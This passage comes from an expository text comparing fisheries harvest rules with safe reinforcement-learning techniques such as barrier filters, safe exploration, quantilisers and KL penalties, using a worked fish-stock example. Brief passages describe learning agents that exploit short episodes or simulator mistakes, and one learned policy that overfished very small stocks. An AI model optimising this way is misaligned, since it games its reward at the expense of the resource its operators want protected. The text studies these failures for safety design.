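Some rules depend on more than the size of the stock. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) describes the rule that American managers used for Pacific sardine from 1998 to 2012. They subtracted a cut-off of 150,000 tonnes from the estimated biomass, multiplied the rest by a fraction between 5 and 15 per cent that depended on sea temperature, and took 87 per cent of the result to reflect the share of the stock in American waters. At the highest fraction, a stock of a million tonnes gave a quota of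 about 111,000 tonnes, or 11 per cent of the fish, while a stock of 300,000 tonnes gave about 20,000 tonnes, or 6.5 per cent.

The temperature readings came from a pier in California. By 2013 scientists had found that these readings no longer followed the same trends as most other measures of offshore temperature, which made them a much weaker basis for the rule. Managers revised the rule in 2014. Rules that adapt to the environment can still work well when the signal is reliable. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared rules on three stocks whose breeding success changes over time. Adaptive rules kept more fish in the water in poor periods and raised yields when conditions improved.

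### A cap on how fast the margin shrinks

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving a chosen set of states. For a fishery, that set is every stock size at or above the limit $B_{lim}$, and the margin is $h(B) = B - B_{lim}$. A control barrier function is a measure like this margin, together with a condition on how it may change. In the version for yearly steps that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, with $\alpha$ for the permitted fraction, the condition is

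$$h(B_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(B_t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth each year. After $t$ years, at least $(1-\alpha)^t$ of the original margin is left. This fraction is never negative, so the stock never drops below its limit. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves the general result in two lines.

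Next year's stock is this year's stock plus growth $G(B)$ minus the harvest $H$. Putting that into the condition and rearranging gives a ceiling on the harvest:

$$H \le G(B) + \alpha\,(B - B_{lim})$$

The fleet may take up to the stock's growth for the year plus a tenth of the margin. The table compares this ceiling with the sloped rule, in thousands of tonnes. The stock grows in yearly steps.

| Stock | Growth in a year | Sloped rule | Barrier ceiling |
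|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 40 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 0 | 4.6 |

At a stock of 30, the sloped rule leaves 5.4 thousand tonnes of the year's growth in the sea, so the stock rebuilds, while the barrier ceiling leaves none. At the limit of 20, the sloped rule closes the fishery, but the barrier lets the fleet take all the growth and hold the stock there indefinitely.

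The last row shows the two rules for a stock that is already below the limit. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) explain in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that a barrier function also draws a system back towards the safe set from outside. But in this example it only requires the shortfall to shrink by a tenth each year. A stock of 15, fished as much as this rule permits, would take almost seven years to halve its distance from the limit. If the fishery were closed, the stock would be back at 20 after one year.

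Suppose two fleets each start with a stock of 30 and always catch the maximum allowed, one under the sloped rule and the other under the barrier. After ten years, the stock has risen to 48 under the sloped rule and fallen to 23.5 under the barrier. The barrier fleet has caught more in total, 84 thousand tonnes against 78 thousand, but the sloped-rule fleet overtakes it in year 13. An agent trained on ten-year episodes would therefore score higher by catching the maximum the barrier allows, even as that maximum falls.

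Engineers use a barrier as a filter, which makes the smallest change to the agent's proposed action that satisfies the condition. The agent can still take less than the maximum. At a stock of 30, the filter cuts a proposed catch of 12 to 9.4 but leaves a proposed catch of 5 unchanged. By Clark's formula for the most profitable stock, an owner of this fishery would want a stock below 20 only at a discount rate above 24 per cent a year. An agent with a lower discount rate that knew the growth curve would choose to keep a larger stock, so the filter would seldom change its catch. The barrier sets a limit and lets the reward determine the target, while the sloped rule also steers the stock towards 50.

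The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. At $\alpha = 1$ it allows any catch that leaves next year's stock at or above 20, so at a stock of 30 it allows a catch of up to 18.4. The filter then acts as a shield, which overrides the agent only when an action would break the limit. Salmon managers apply the same idea, called constant escapement, when they let a fixed number of fish through to spawn and catch the rest. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which presents a filter for race drivers, contrasts hard overrides with the smoother corrections of a barrier function. But a barrier function does not in general cover every state from which the driver could still stay safe.

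*CBF-RL* (2025) applies the filter only during training. The filter corrects the agent's proposed actions and adds a reward for safety, and the trained policy then acts without the filter. This saves computation on a robot, but in a fishery it would remove the one check that still works when the real stock behaves differently from the simulated one.

Barrier functions are also harder to find than this example suggests. The margin above 20 works because a logistic stock of 20 grows whenever fishing stops. If the stock has a minimum viable size of 20 and the manager sets the limit at 15, a stock of 16 shrinks by about 1.1 a year without fishing. The formula then gives a catch ceiling of about −1.0, which the fleet could meet only by adding fish to the stock. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main challenge of the method is finding a barrier that the available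 actions can always respect. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) calls this difficulty a well-known drawback. A sloped rule with the same misplaced limit would also fail, because it can do no more than close the fishery.

### What a wrong estimate does

Both rules depend on an estimate of the stock. Suppose the true stock is 20 but the survey estimates it at 30. The sloped rule sets a quota of 3, so after growth of 6.4 the stock is 23.4 the next year. The barrier rule allows a catch of up to 9.4, and if the fleet takes all of it, the stock falls to 17. The proof that the stock could never drop below 20 does not cover this case, because it assumed an exact estimate.

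At a true stock of 20, any overestimate makes the barrier ceiling too high. The sloped rule still lets the stock grow until the reading passes 37, an overestimate of 86 per cent. Its slope buffers against error, although the formula has no error term.

Errors that persist for years do more damage than a single bad survey. This table shows where a stock of 30 ends up if the estimate is always too high by the same proportion and the fleet always takes the maximum. The constant rate is 0.2, which gives maximum sustainable yield.

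| Estimate | Constant rate | Sloped rule | Barrier ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 50% too high | 25 | 26 | 6 |
| Twice the true stock | 0 | 18 | 4 |

The slope makes almost no difference when the estimate is 50 per cent too high. When the estimate is double the true stock, a constant rate wipes out the stock, while the sloped rule holds it slightly below its limit. The barrier ceiling does badly with either error. A designer could move the barrier up to 40, the top of the buffer, but a true stock of 20 estimated at 30 would then have a ceiling of 7.4 and would still shrink.

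Control engineers know about this weakness. Rober, Jia and How (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that most safety filters assume perfect state information. In their test with a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, an ordinary barrier filter let the robot hit an obstacle after the robot's position estimate had drifted. A filter they trained to allow for such errors got the robot through, but it has no formal guarantee.

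Existing remedies tighten the condition in one of two ways. Some evaluate it at the estimated state and subtract a safety term. The version by Nanayakkara and colleagues does not require knowing how large the errors are. The system stays within the limit when errors are small and can exceed it by a bounded amount when they are larger. Other methods look for an action that is safe for every state the system might be in. Rober and colleagues found that methods with a safety term tend to allow collisions as errors grow, and that methods covering every possible state become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer round an obstacle.

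Fisheries avoid the steering problem because, in the logistic model, less fishing is always safer. If the true stock is certain to be within 10 of the estimate, an estimate of 30 means the stock is between 20 and 40. The catch ceiling in that range is lowest at a stock of 20, where it is 6.4, so a fleet that stays within 6.4 cannot push the stock below the limit. This worst-case method needs a firm bound on the error, which surveys do not provide, as the northern cod assessments showed.

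An engineer could also use the sloped rule as the filter, cutting any larger catch the agent proposes down to the rule's quota. The agent then couldn't exceed the quota even when doing so was safe. A simulation of walleye in Canadian lakes gives an idea of how much such a restriction reduces the catch.

### The price of caution in Alberta's lakes

Managers of about 30 walleye lakes in Alberta set a yearly limit on the catch. In the 2025 version of their study, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues simulated a walleye population with 20 age classes. In most years the number of young fish varies moderately, but each year has a 2.5 per cent chance of producing 10 to 30 times as many as usual. An episode lasts 1,000 years, long enough for about 25 such booms. Every year the policy receives a noisy biomass estimate and sets a harvest rate.

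They compared five policies:

- the best constant harvest rate
- Canada's default sloped rule, with that constant rate as its top rate
- a sloped rule with all three parameters tuned by repeated simulation
- a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning on the biomass estimate
- a larger network that also received the average weight of the fish.

They scored these policies in three ways. The first score is the total harvest. The second is risk-averse and raises each year's harvest to the power of 0.6, which favours steady catches over rare large ones. The third, the trophy score, counts only fish above age ten. They tuned or trained the policies separately for each score, then ran each one for 500 episodes. The table gives the averages.

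| Policy | Total harvest | Risk-averse | Trophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Default sloped rule | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
| Tuned sloped rule | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| Learning, biomass only | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| Learning, biomass and weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

On total harvest, Canada's default rule fell about 10 per cent short of the best policy. Individual episodes varied by about 25 either way, so a manager would struggle to see the difference in one, but across 500 episodes it is far too large to be chance. The neural networks did no better than a sloped rule with three well-chosen numbers. *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, the Quantitative Fisheries Center's briefing on the project, likewise concludes that learning could not beat the classic solutions when the objective was simply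 yield or a steady catch.

The tuned rule has the same shape as the default but is much less cautious. By the study's definitions, the default closes the fishery below about 0.73 kilograms of fish per hectare and levels off at a harvest rate of 13 per cent. The tuned rule allows fishing from 0.42 kilograms and rises to a rate of 63 per cent at 2.13 kilograms. It sets a higher harvest rate than the default at every stock size above its own cut-off, and its rate is highest after a boom.

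With the trophy score, the network that also observed average weight did 39 per cent better than the default and 32 per cent better than the best of the other policies. After a boom, it let the fish grow for years without harvesting them, then took up to three-quarters of them in a short burst. Biomass alone cannot guide this strategy because it does not show how old the fish are. The tuned sloped rule scored lower than the default, even though the tuning could have found the default. The search must have missed better settings, so the tuned rules' scores are not upper bounds on what a sloped rule can achieve.

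None of the three scores includes a separate penalty for collapse, so depleting the stock hurts a policy's score only by reducing later harvests. The simulated walleye also have no depensation, so a small stock can always regrow, and a boom occurs every 40 years on average. The study therefore measures how much a policy loses by being cautious, but not the benefit of that caution. A 10 per cent loss may be worth accepting for a stock with a point of no return, but may not be for one that always recovers.

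Montealegre-Mora and colleagues penalised near-extinction in *Pretty darn good control*, their 2023 study of interacting species. An episode of up to 200 years ended early if any species fell to about a tenth of its natural level or less, and the agent lost $100/t$ points, where $t$ was the year. In the hardest setting, which had three species, two of them fished, and a falling growth rate, early endings were common under a constant fishing rate and under constant escapement, and rare under the learned policy. Lowering the constant fishing rate by a fifth prevented most of them but reduced the catch considerably. The study did not test a sloped rule, and it gave every policy an exact count of the fish. The penalty also shrank from 10 points in year 10 to half a point in year 200, so the agent lost very little for a late collapse.

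In the simplest setting, with one species, the learned policy mostly stopped fishing when the stock was low, but it fished hard at some very small stock sizes. The researchers suspect that it learned this behavior early in training, when the stock often crashed and catching the last fish earned more than leaving them. Later the policy avoided crashes so well that it rarely encountered such small stocks and had little chance to unlearn the behavior. A sloped rule avoids this problem because it specifies how hard to fish at every stock size.

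### Testing a rule before anyone fishes by it

Fisheries scientists test candidate rules by management strategy evaluation (MSE), a simulation of the fishery together with the people who manage it. One simulated year runs as follows:

1. An "operating model" holds the true stock, which the simulated manager never sees.
2. The model generates survey and catch data, with realistic errors.
3. The manager estimates the stock from those data alone.
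4. The harvest control rule turns the estimate into a quota.
5. The fleet takes a catch, which may exceed the quota.
6. The true stock grows and shrinks accordingly, and the next year begins.

Scientists repeat this over simulated decades, with many random draws and several operating models. The manager's assessment may rest on wrong assumptions, as a real one might. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *MLMA Master Plan Appendix L. Guidance for Conducting Management Strategy Evaluation* lists this as a strength of the method because it lets scientists see how a rule performs when the manager's value for a biological quantity differs from the true one.

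Such a test can also expose the effects of delay. With exact, current readings, a fleet fishing at the barrier ceiling never pushes the example stock below the limit of 20. If the readings are exact but two years old, and the stock has been steady at 30, the fleet breaks the limit in the tenth year because each ceiling is based on a larger stock than the one in the water. Under the sloped rule with the same delay, old readings of a growing stock make the quotas too low, and the stock overshoots to 55 before settling near 50.

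Lapeyrolerie and colleagues describe MSE as "closely analogous" to reinforcement learning. Both use a simulator to score policies, but in MSE researchers compare a handful of human-proposed rules, whereas a learning agent generates and tries a huge number of its own. The larger search can turn up strategies that nobody thought of, like the bursts of trophy fishing. It also gives the agent more chances to find a policy that works only because of a mistake in the simulator.

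Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning are less demanding than the fishery trials that Punt and colleagues recommend. They typically train and test a policy in the same simulator, with an exact cost signal, and report average reward and average cost, as CRAX does. The fishery trials use a "reference" set of the most plausible models of the fishery and a "robustness" set of less likely ones. The range of models should be wide enough that data collected once the rule is in use will usually narrow it. An agent tested to this standard would have to meet its constraint in simulators it had never trained in, with noisy, late observations and actions that didn't always take effect as ordered.

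MSE also keeps conflicting goals separate, whereas a learning agent needs a single reward, perhaps with a few constraints beside it. Punt and colleagues report that attempts to combine catch, stability and risk into one score have generally failed, because decision-makers want to see how each rule does on each goal. The goals have to be specific. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harvest Strategies* gives the examples of a 5 per cent risk of breaching the limit and a 75 per cent chance of rebuilding a stock within ten years. For Pacific sardine, the measures included how often the fishery would close, how long closures would last, and how often the stock would drop below 400,000 tonnes, a rough sign that its predators might go hungry.

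Trials can't cover every situation, so the best-practice guidelines include a clause for "exceptional circumstances", which states in advance when managers may override the rule, such as when a survey it depends on is lost. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, managers also typically re-evaluate a rule every three to five years. An agent that sets its own harvest would also need a list of conditions under which its operators take over and a date for testing it again.

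## Learning about a stock without destroying it

Harvest rules and barrier functions both require someone to know where to set a limit. For a stock with a point of no return, the most useful data would come from stock sizes just above and just below that point, but a manager who collects data from below it has already lost the stock.

### The threshold nobody has seen in northern cod

Northern cod had lost almost 99 per cent of its spawning stock by 1992, so if the species suffers from depensation, the signs should be easiest to find after that collapse. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, looked for them and found none. The number of young fish per spawner showed no obvious decline even at the smallest spawning stock on record. There was also no evidence that harp seals were eating enough cod to keep the stock small. The main obstacle to recovery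 seems to be a shortage of capelin, which cod eat.

Regular thinks the stock has probably not yet been small enough to show depensation. That is plausible, but the data would look the same if cod had no depensation threshold. To tell the two apart, Canada would have to fish the stock below its lowest recorded size and see whether it recovered. Regular recommends keeping the limit at the stock size where recruitment falls to half its maximum, which should be well above any threshold and can be set without knowing where the threshold is.

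### Fishing on purpose to learn

Adaptive management treats harvest decisions partly as experiments. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed it in the mid-1970s, partly out of frustration with attempts to predict from models, according to *Adaptive management: where are we now*. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, describe the problem it was meant to avoid. A manager fits a curve to past data, calculates the best harvest and holds the stock at the corresponding size. All later data then come from that one size, so they can't show whether another would have been better. *Adaptive Probing Strategies for Age-Structured Fish Stocks* found that even correcting for errors in abundance estimates did not let managers recognise that they were overfishing.

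Walters and Hilborn's test case was sockeye salmon in the Fraser River in British Columbia. Except in the peak years, which came every four years, managers let about 1 million fish through to spawn each year. They seem to have assumed that more spawners would crowd the spawning grounds and produce fewer young. Two standard curves fitted the data about equally well. One includes this crowding effect, while on the other the number of young levels off but never falls. Walters and Hilborn simulated four policies under each curve. After each experiment, the simulated manager switched to the best policy for the true curve. The table shows the total future catch in millions of fish, discounted at 4 per cent per salmon generation. The last column weights the results for the two curves using Walters and Hilborn's illustrative 70 per cent chance of crowding.

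| Spawners let through each year | Crowding is real | No crowding | Expected catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million, indefinitely | 77.2 | 92.4 | 81.8 |
| 1.5 million for 15 years | 77.8 | 108.2 | 86.9 |
| 2.0 million for 5 years | 75.4 | 110.9 | 86.1 |
| 3.0 million for 3 years | 71.7 | 110.6 | 83.4 |

All three experiments have a higher expected catch than the existing policy, and the mildest does slightly better even if crowding is real. How bold an experiment should be depends on the discount rate, because the losses come before the gains. At 1 per cent per generation, the five-year experiment is best unless crowding is more than 60 per cent likely. At rates above 20 per cent, the mildest is best unless crowding is less than 20 per cent likely.

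The Fraser experiments leave more fish in the river, so the worst likely outcome is a few years of smaller catches. Finding a point of no return requires an experiment that leaves fewer. Walters and Hilborn also studied a newly opened fishery, where they expected heavy fishing to be a worthwhile way to measure productivity. They found it worthwhile only if the stock already appeared very productive, because an unproductive stock would then need a period without fishing to recover. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters, 1997) gives Pacific halibut as a case where the decisive experiment would be too risky. To learn whether fishing or the environment drove the swings in the number of young halibut, managers would have had to keep fishing hard while the stock declined. Adaptive management can therefore show what a larger stock would yield, but it is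 a dangerous way to find the smallest stock that can recover.

Few managers adopted even the safer kind of experiment. *Optimum Escapements in the Face of Alternative Recruitment Hypotheses* recommended regular experiments in every fishery management plan. Yet of the 25 planning exercises Walters had joined by 1997, only seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had a sound statistical design. Ten years later, *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which had never reached the experimental stage. In that paper, Walters attributes this to too little money for monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and too few people willing to lead the work.

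Experiments on fish stocks are also costly because populations respond slowly. Walters notes that fish and other vertebrate populations seldom show their full response in less than a decade or two, and that at discount rates of 3 per cent or more such experiments rarely seem worthwhile. Smaller trials are cheaper but can miss the effect. Canadian officials proposed testing the Fraser hypothesis at one or a few spawning sites, but Walters and Hilborn objected that salmon might recolonise abandoned sites only if the whole run grew.

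### Borrowed limits and slow starts

Annex II of the United Nations agreement offers an alternative to experimenting on a poorly known stock. Under paragraph 6, states must set provisional reference points even when they have little or no information. They may base these on similar, better-known stocks, and they must monitor the fishery more closely so that they can revise the provisional points.

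Borrowing from similar stocks lets managers learn from another fishery's collapse. It also works fairly well when harm is slow to appear, because the damage to the other stock has had time to show. But someone has to judge which stocks are similar, and ICES's limits vary widely even when expressed as shares of unfished biomass. Revising a provisional limit is also risky, because managers could lower it after a few years of reassuring surveys, before the effects of fishing in those years have appeared.

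The Antarctic fisheries commission, CCAMLR, controls how fast a fishery can grow. The UK Government's *Guidance on CCAMLR Fisheries* explains that the commission classifies fisheries as new, exploratory, established, closed or lapsed, based partly on how much information it has about them. For an exploratory fishery, CCAMLR sets a yearly catch limit "not substantially above" what is needed to collect the planned data and carry out the required evaluations, and catches cannot rise beyond that level until the results are in.

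CCAMLR's rules also call for evaluating how long the harvested, dependent and related populations take to respond to fishing. If a stock takes ten years to respond, five good years are weak evidence that the catch is safe. The method therefore requires some idea of the response time and a first catch small enough to do no lasting harm.

### Keeping a way back

Many exploration algorithms in reinforcement learning favour states that the agent has rarely visited, which is reasonable only if the agent can recover from any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) adds the requirement that whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. For a robot helicopter, this means being able to land safely. For a fishing agent, the home state could be a healthy stock.

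To calculate the chance of returning, the agent needs a belief, which is a set of possible models of the world with a probability for each. Suppose the example stock has fallen to 15 thousand tonnes, and the agent gives equal probability to two models, one in which the stock follows the logistic curve and one in which it has a minimum viable size of 20. Without fishing, the stock would grow by 5.1 in the first case and shrink by 1.3 in the second. There is only a 50 per cent chance that the stock can recover, but an agent that planned with the average growth of 1.9 would treat it as safe. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar example to show that averages are not enough. Checking the full requirement is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly.

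A policy can meet this requirement and still cause harm late on. The method's standard version draws the recall time at random. At a discount factor of 0.9, the recall comes in year 29 or later less than 5 per cent of the time, so the earlier policy that destroys the stock in year 29 passes a 95 per cent safety level. The algorithm replans after every step, so it would reject that policy as the collapse came closer, if its belief included the threshold. A belief based only on the cod data might give a threshold very little weight.

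### Growing a safe set

An agent can sometimes find a threshold without crossing it. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) describe an agent that starts with a few states known to be safe and measures a "safety feature" there. If this feature can change only by a limited amount from one state to the next, a reading well within the safe range shows that nearby states are safe too. The agent visits the most informative of these states, provided it can also get back, and so expands the set of states it knows to be safe. Turchetta et al. prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach and never enters an unsafe state.

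For a fish stock, the safety feature could be yearly growth without fishing, which must stay above zero. The example stock has a minimum viable size of 20. Suppose the agent knows that growth changes by at most 0.6 for each unit of stock. At a stock of 50, growth is 15, so growth cannot reach zero at any stock above 25. At 25, the agent measures growth of 1.9, so growth must stay positive down to about 22. Repeating this brings the agent closer to 20 without going below it.

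The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.6. On the logistic curve, growth never changes by more than 0.4 per unit of stock as the stock falls from 50 to zero. If a stock had followed that curve down to 25, the agent would measure growth of 7.5 there. An engineer who assumed a maximum slope of 0.4 would then judge every stock above about 6 to be safe, even if growth turned negative at 20. Cod data that show no deterioration could lead to the same mistake.

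Survey error also makes growth hard to measure. If surveys are typically off by 20 per cent, the difference between two surveys of a stock of 25 has an error of about 7, nearly four times the growth of 1.9. The agent would have to keep the stock close to the threshold for years to get a reliable average, and a few cold winters could push it across the threshold.

Turchetta and colleagues demonstrated the method on terrain maps for a rover, where the destination of each move was known but the safety of the ground there was not. A fishery manager doesn't know how a given catch will change the stock, because that depends on the growth they are trying to measure. The method also requires a safety reading at each state the agent visits, and a reading taken on arrival will miss harm that appears only years later.

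### Overestimating danger

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) requires much less prior knowledge. The agent receives only a signal of whether it has failed, which it uses to train a "critic", a function that estimates the probability of failure after each action. Training raises the estimates for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the data. The estimates therefore tend to be most pessimistic where the agent has least experience, much like a buffer that grows with uncertainty. Before acting, the agent redraws its action up to 100 times to find one with a low enough estimate. In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods.

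Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent cannot avoid all failures if it has to learn from its own. A simulated robot can start again after a fall, but a fish stock might not recover from a collapse. A long delay between an action and the resulting failure makes the critic, which estimates the probability of failure, even less reliable if it discounts future failures, because its estimate for a distant failure is then low even when that failure is certain.

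More recent methods offer stronger guarantees, but these also have conditions. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its agent stops breaking the constraint altogether, but only after an estimation phase in which each policy may break it by a bounded amount. The bound on the length of that phase includes a term that grows with the fourth power of the episode length. Slow harm requires long episodes, so the estimation phase could last longest for the harms that are slowest to appear.

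Too much caution can also hinder learning. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that heavy penalties for early violations can leave an agent stuck with a poor policy. They add learned information about safety to the agent's observations, which improved performance and reduced violations during training.

Every method needs assumptions. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, illustrate this with two untried actions, one with unlimited benefits and the other with unlimited harm. An agent that knows nothing else can only guess which is which. Their agent assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes. It can always abstain for a reward of zero, and it acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones. They prove that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss compared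 with the best choices will shrink to zero.

Closing a fishery resembles abstaining in Liaw and Plaut's model, but surveys of a closed fishery still show how fast the stock grows, whereas an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened. The model also has no stock to run down, because each new situation is independent of what the agent did before. The agent sees the reward, and with it any harm, in the same round.

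### Learning from simulated collapses

In a simulator, an agent can cross a threshold any number of times. Besides their quota study, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues trained an agent to manage an ecosystem with a tipping point. Conditions worsen steadily from a starting value of 0.19, and at about 0.215 the ecosystem collapses into a poor state. To reverse the collapse, the agent has to bring the value down to 0.165. Each year it chooses how much effort to put into conservation, and doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

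The rule used for comparison exactly offset each year's deterioration, which left the ecosystem so close to the tipping point that random shocks eventually pushed most of the 100 simulated runs over it. The trained agent spent more at first to move further from the tipping point, and had overtaken the rule by about step 200 of 500. It usually rescued the few ecosystems that collapsed anyway, but gave up on three.

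The agent learned to keep a buffer without being told to, but only because the researchers had built the tipping point into the simulator. A simulator fitted to the cod data might not include one. Designers could train an agent on many possible thresholds, much as fisheries scientists test rules on several operating models, but they would still have to choose the range.

Simulators also become less reliable the further ahead they predict. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) identifies compounding errors as a fundamental limitation of existing safe methods on long tasks. Its agent divides a task into intermediate goals and uses a learned model to simulate the steps towards each one. The agent consistently stayed within its safety budget in difficult navigation and manipulation tasks. If a model always overestimated the next year's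 fish stock by 2 per cent, the error would compound to 49 per cent over 20 years, and intermediate goals would not correct the bias.

### When the damage comes late

*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) surveys systems in which readings or commands arrive late, and recommends limiting cumulative cost as a natural way to handle delayed violations. These limits count late harm, but the agent learns of that harm only after it has happened.

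Suppose an agent tries to find the threshold of 20 by lowering the stock from 30 by one unit a year. It closes the fishery once it sees that growth without fishing has fallen below 0.5. With current readings, it stops at a stock of 21, which can still recover. If the readings are five years old, the stock drops below 20 in year 11, while the latest reading still shows growth of 1.5. The agent closes the fishery in year 14 at a stock of 16, which is too small to recover.

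Turchetta and colleagues' safe set, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic and Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent all assume that an agent will find out whether one step was harmful before it takes many more. That assumption fails here. Moldovan and Abbeel's return path can work despite a delay, but only if the agent's belief already describes the harm to come. The problem is worse for agents that act often, since one that acts daily takes more than 1,800 further steps in five years.

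Exploring more slowly reduces the danger because the stock falls less during the delay. If the agent in the example lowered the stock by only 0.2 a year, it would close the fishery after 48 years, with the stock at 20.4, just in time. CCAMLR follows the same logic by combining small catches with estimated response times, but none of the algorithms above ties its pace to how long harm takes to appear. An engineer could add such a rule, but would need an upper bound on the delay. For a new kind of stock, that bound might have to come from a similar stock, as in paragraph 6.

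## Objectives that hold back

Slow exploration and hard limits both require some idea of where the danger is. A designer can also change the objective so that the agent harvests somewhat less than it could at every stock size. Fisheries managers do this when they aim below the harvest rate that gives maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and they give up little catch in the long run.

### Giving up a little yield

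In the logistic model, the example stock has an MSY of 10 thousand tonnes at a harvest rate of 0.2. Fishing at three-quarters of that rate reduces the catch by 6 per cent, to 9.4 thousand tonnes, and makes the stock 25 per cent larger, at 62.5 thousand tonnes instead of 50 thousand.

| Harvest rate | Catch | Stock | Stock if surveys always report double | Years to reach 20 if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
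| 0.20 | 10.0 | 50 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.15 | 9.4 | 62.5 | 25 | 7.6 |
| 0.10 | 7.5 | 75 | 50 | 13.2 |

At the lower rate, the stock survives a survey error that would otherwise wipe it out. If the fish stop breeding, managers have three more years to notice before the stock reaches the limit of 20.

*Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes* (Hilborn, 2010) looks for policies that sustain at least 80 per cent of the MSY. These policies generally keep the stock between 20 and 50 per cent of its unfished size. That range is wide, but Canada's default rule would close the example fishery at the lower end of it. In the logistic model, stocks of 28 and 72 thousand tonnes both yield about 8.1 thousand tonnes a year. An agent scored only on long-run yield would have no reason to prefer the larger stock, so a designer who wants a large stock has to specify that preference.

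The case for restraint is stronger where nets catch several species at once. Hilborn (2012) reports an estimate that up to 30 per cent of marine fish species could fall below a tenth of their unfished abundance if fleets maximised the yield of the whole ecosystem, because some species are more vulnerable to fishing than others. Fishing well below the rate that maximises yield reduces the damage with little loss of catch.

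In February 2024, ICES's *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* (WKNEWREF) calculated reference points for more than 20 stocks. It found benefits in fishing below the MSY rate, but ICES could not easily define a lower rate that would mean the same thing for every stock. The main drawback of a lower rate was a short-term loss of catch. In the example, cutting the rate from 0.2 to 0.15 immediately lowers the catch from 10 to 7.5 thousand tonnes, which recovers to 8.7 after five years and 9.2 after ten.

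### Staying close to trusted behaviour

Machine learning has several objectives that make an agent optimise less hard, though nobody designed them with fish stocks in mind. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a base distribution $P$ of actions that people consider reasonably safe. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks at random from the best fraction $q$:

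$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} P(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives a version that also handles ties. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with the example of a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

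A quantiliser makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. Suppose one in 200 of the plans people would make for a fishery ruins the stock. A quantiliser that picks a whole plan from the top tenth ($q = 0.1$) then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ruining it.

The protection is much weaker if the agent chooses a new harvest rate every year. If a fleet's harvest rate varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 from year to year, the average of 0.2 keeps the example stock at around 50. A quantiliser that ranks these rates by this year's catch and draws from the top tenth fishes at 0.29 on average, and the stock falls to about 27. The fleet might fish this hard in any one year, but it would not do so year after year.

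*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. Historical records are the obvious source, but a base distribution built from the northern cod fleet's records from the late 1980s would consist largely of overfishing.

Another method subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right]$$

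The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) lists such penalties among the routine constraints in training language models.

Suppose people have caught 9 thousand tonnes a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 thousand, and an agent maximises each year's catch minus the penalty. Its average catch is $9 + 4/\beta$ thousand tonnes. With $\beta = 8$ it takes 9.5 thousand tonnes, which a stock of 50 can support. With $\beta = 2$ it takes 11 thousand, which eventually wipes out the stock. The dividing line is $\beta = 4$, but an engineer could not find it without already knowing the MSY.

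The penalty protects the stock better if the reference policy responds to the size of the stock. A harvest control rule would be a good reference because it reduces the catch as the stock declines, so the penalty would grow if the agent kept its catch up.

### Pessimism and impact penalties

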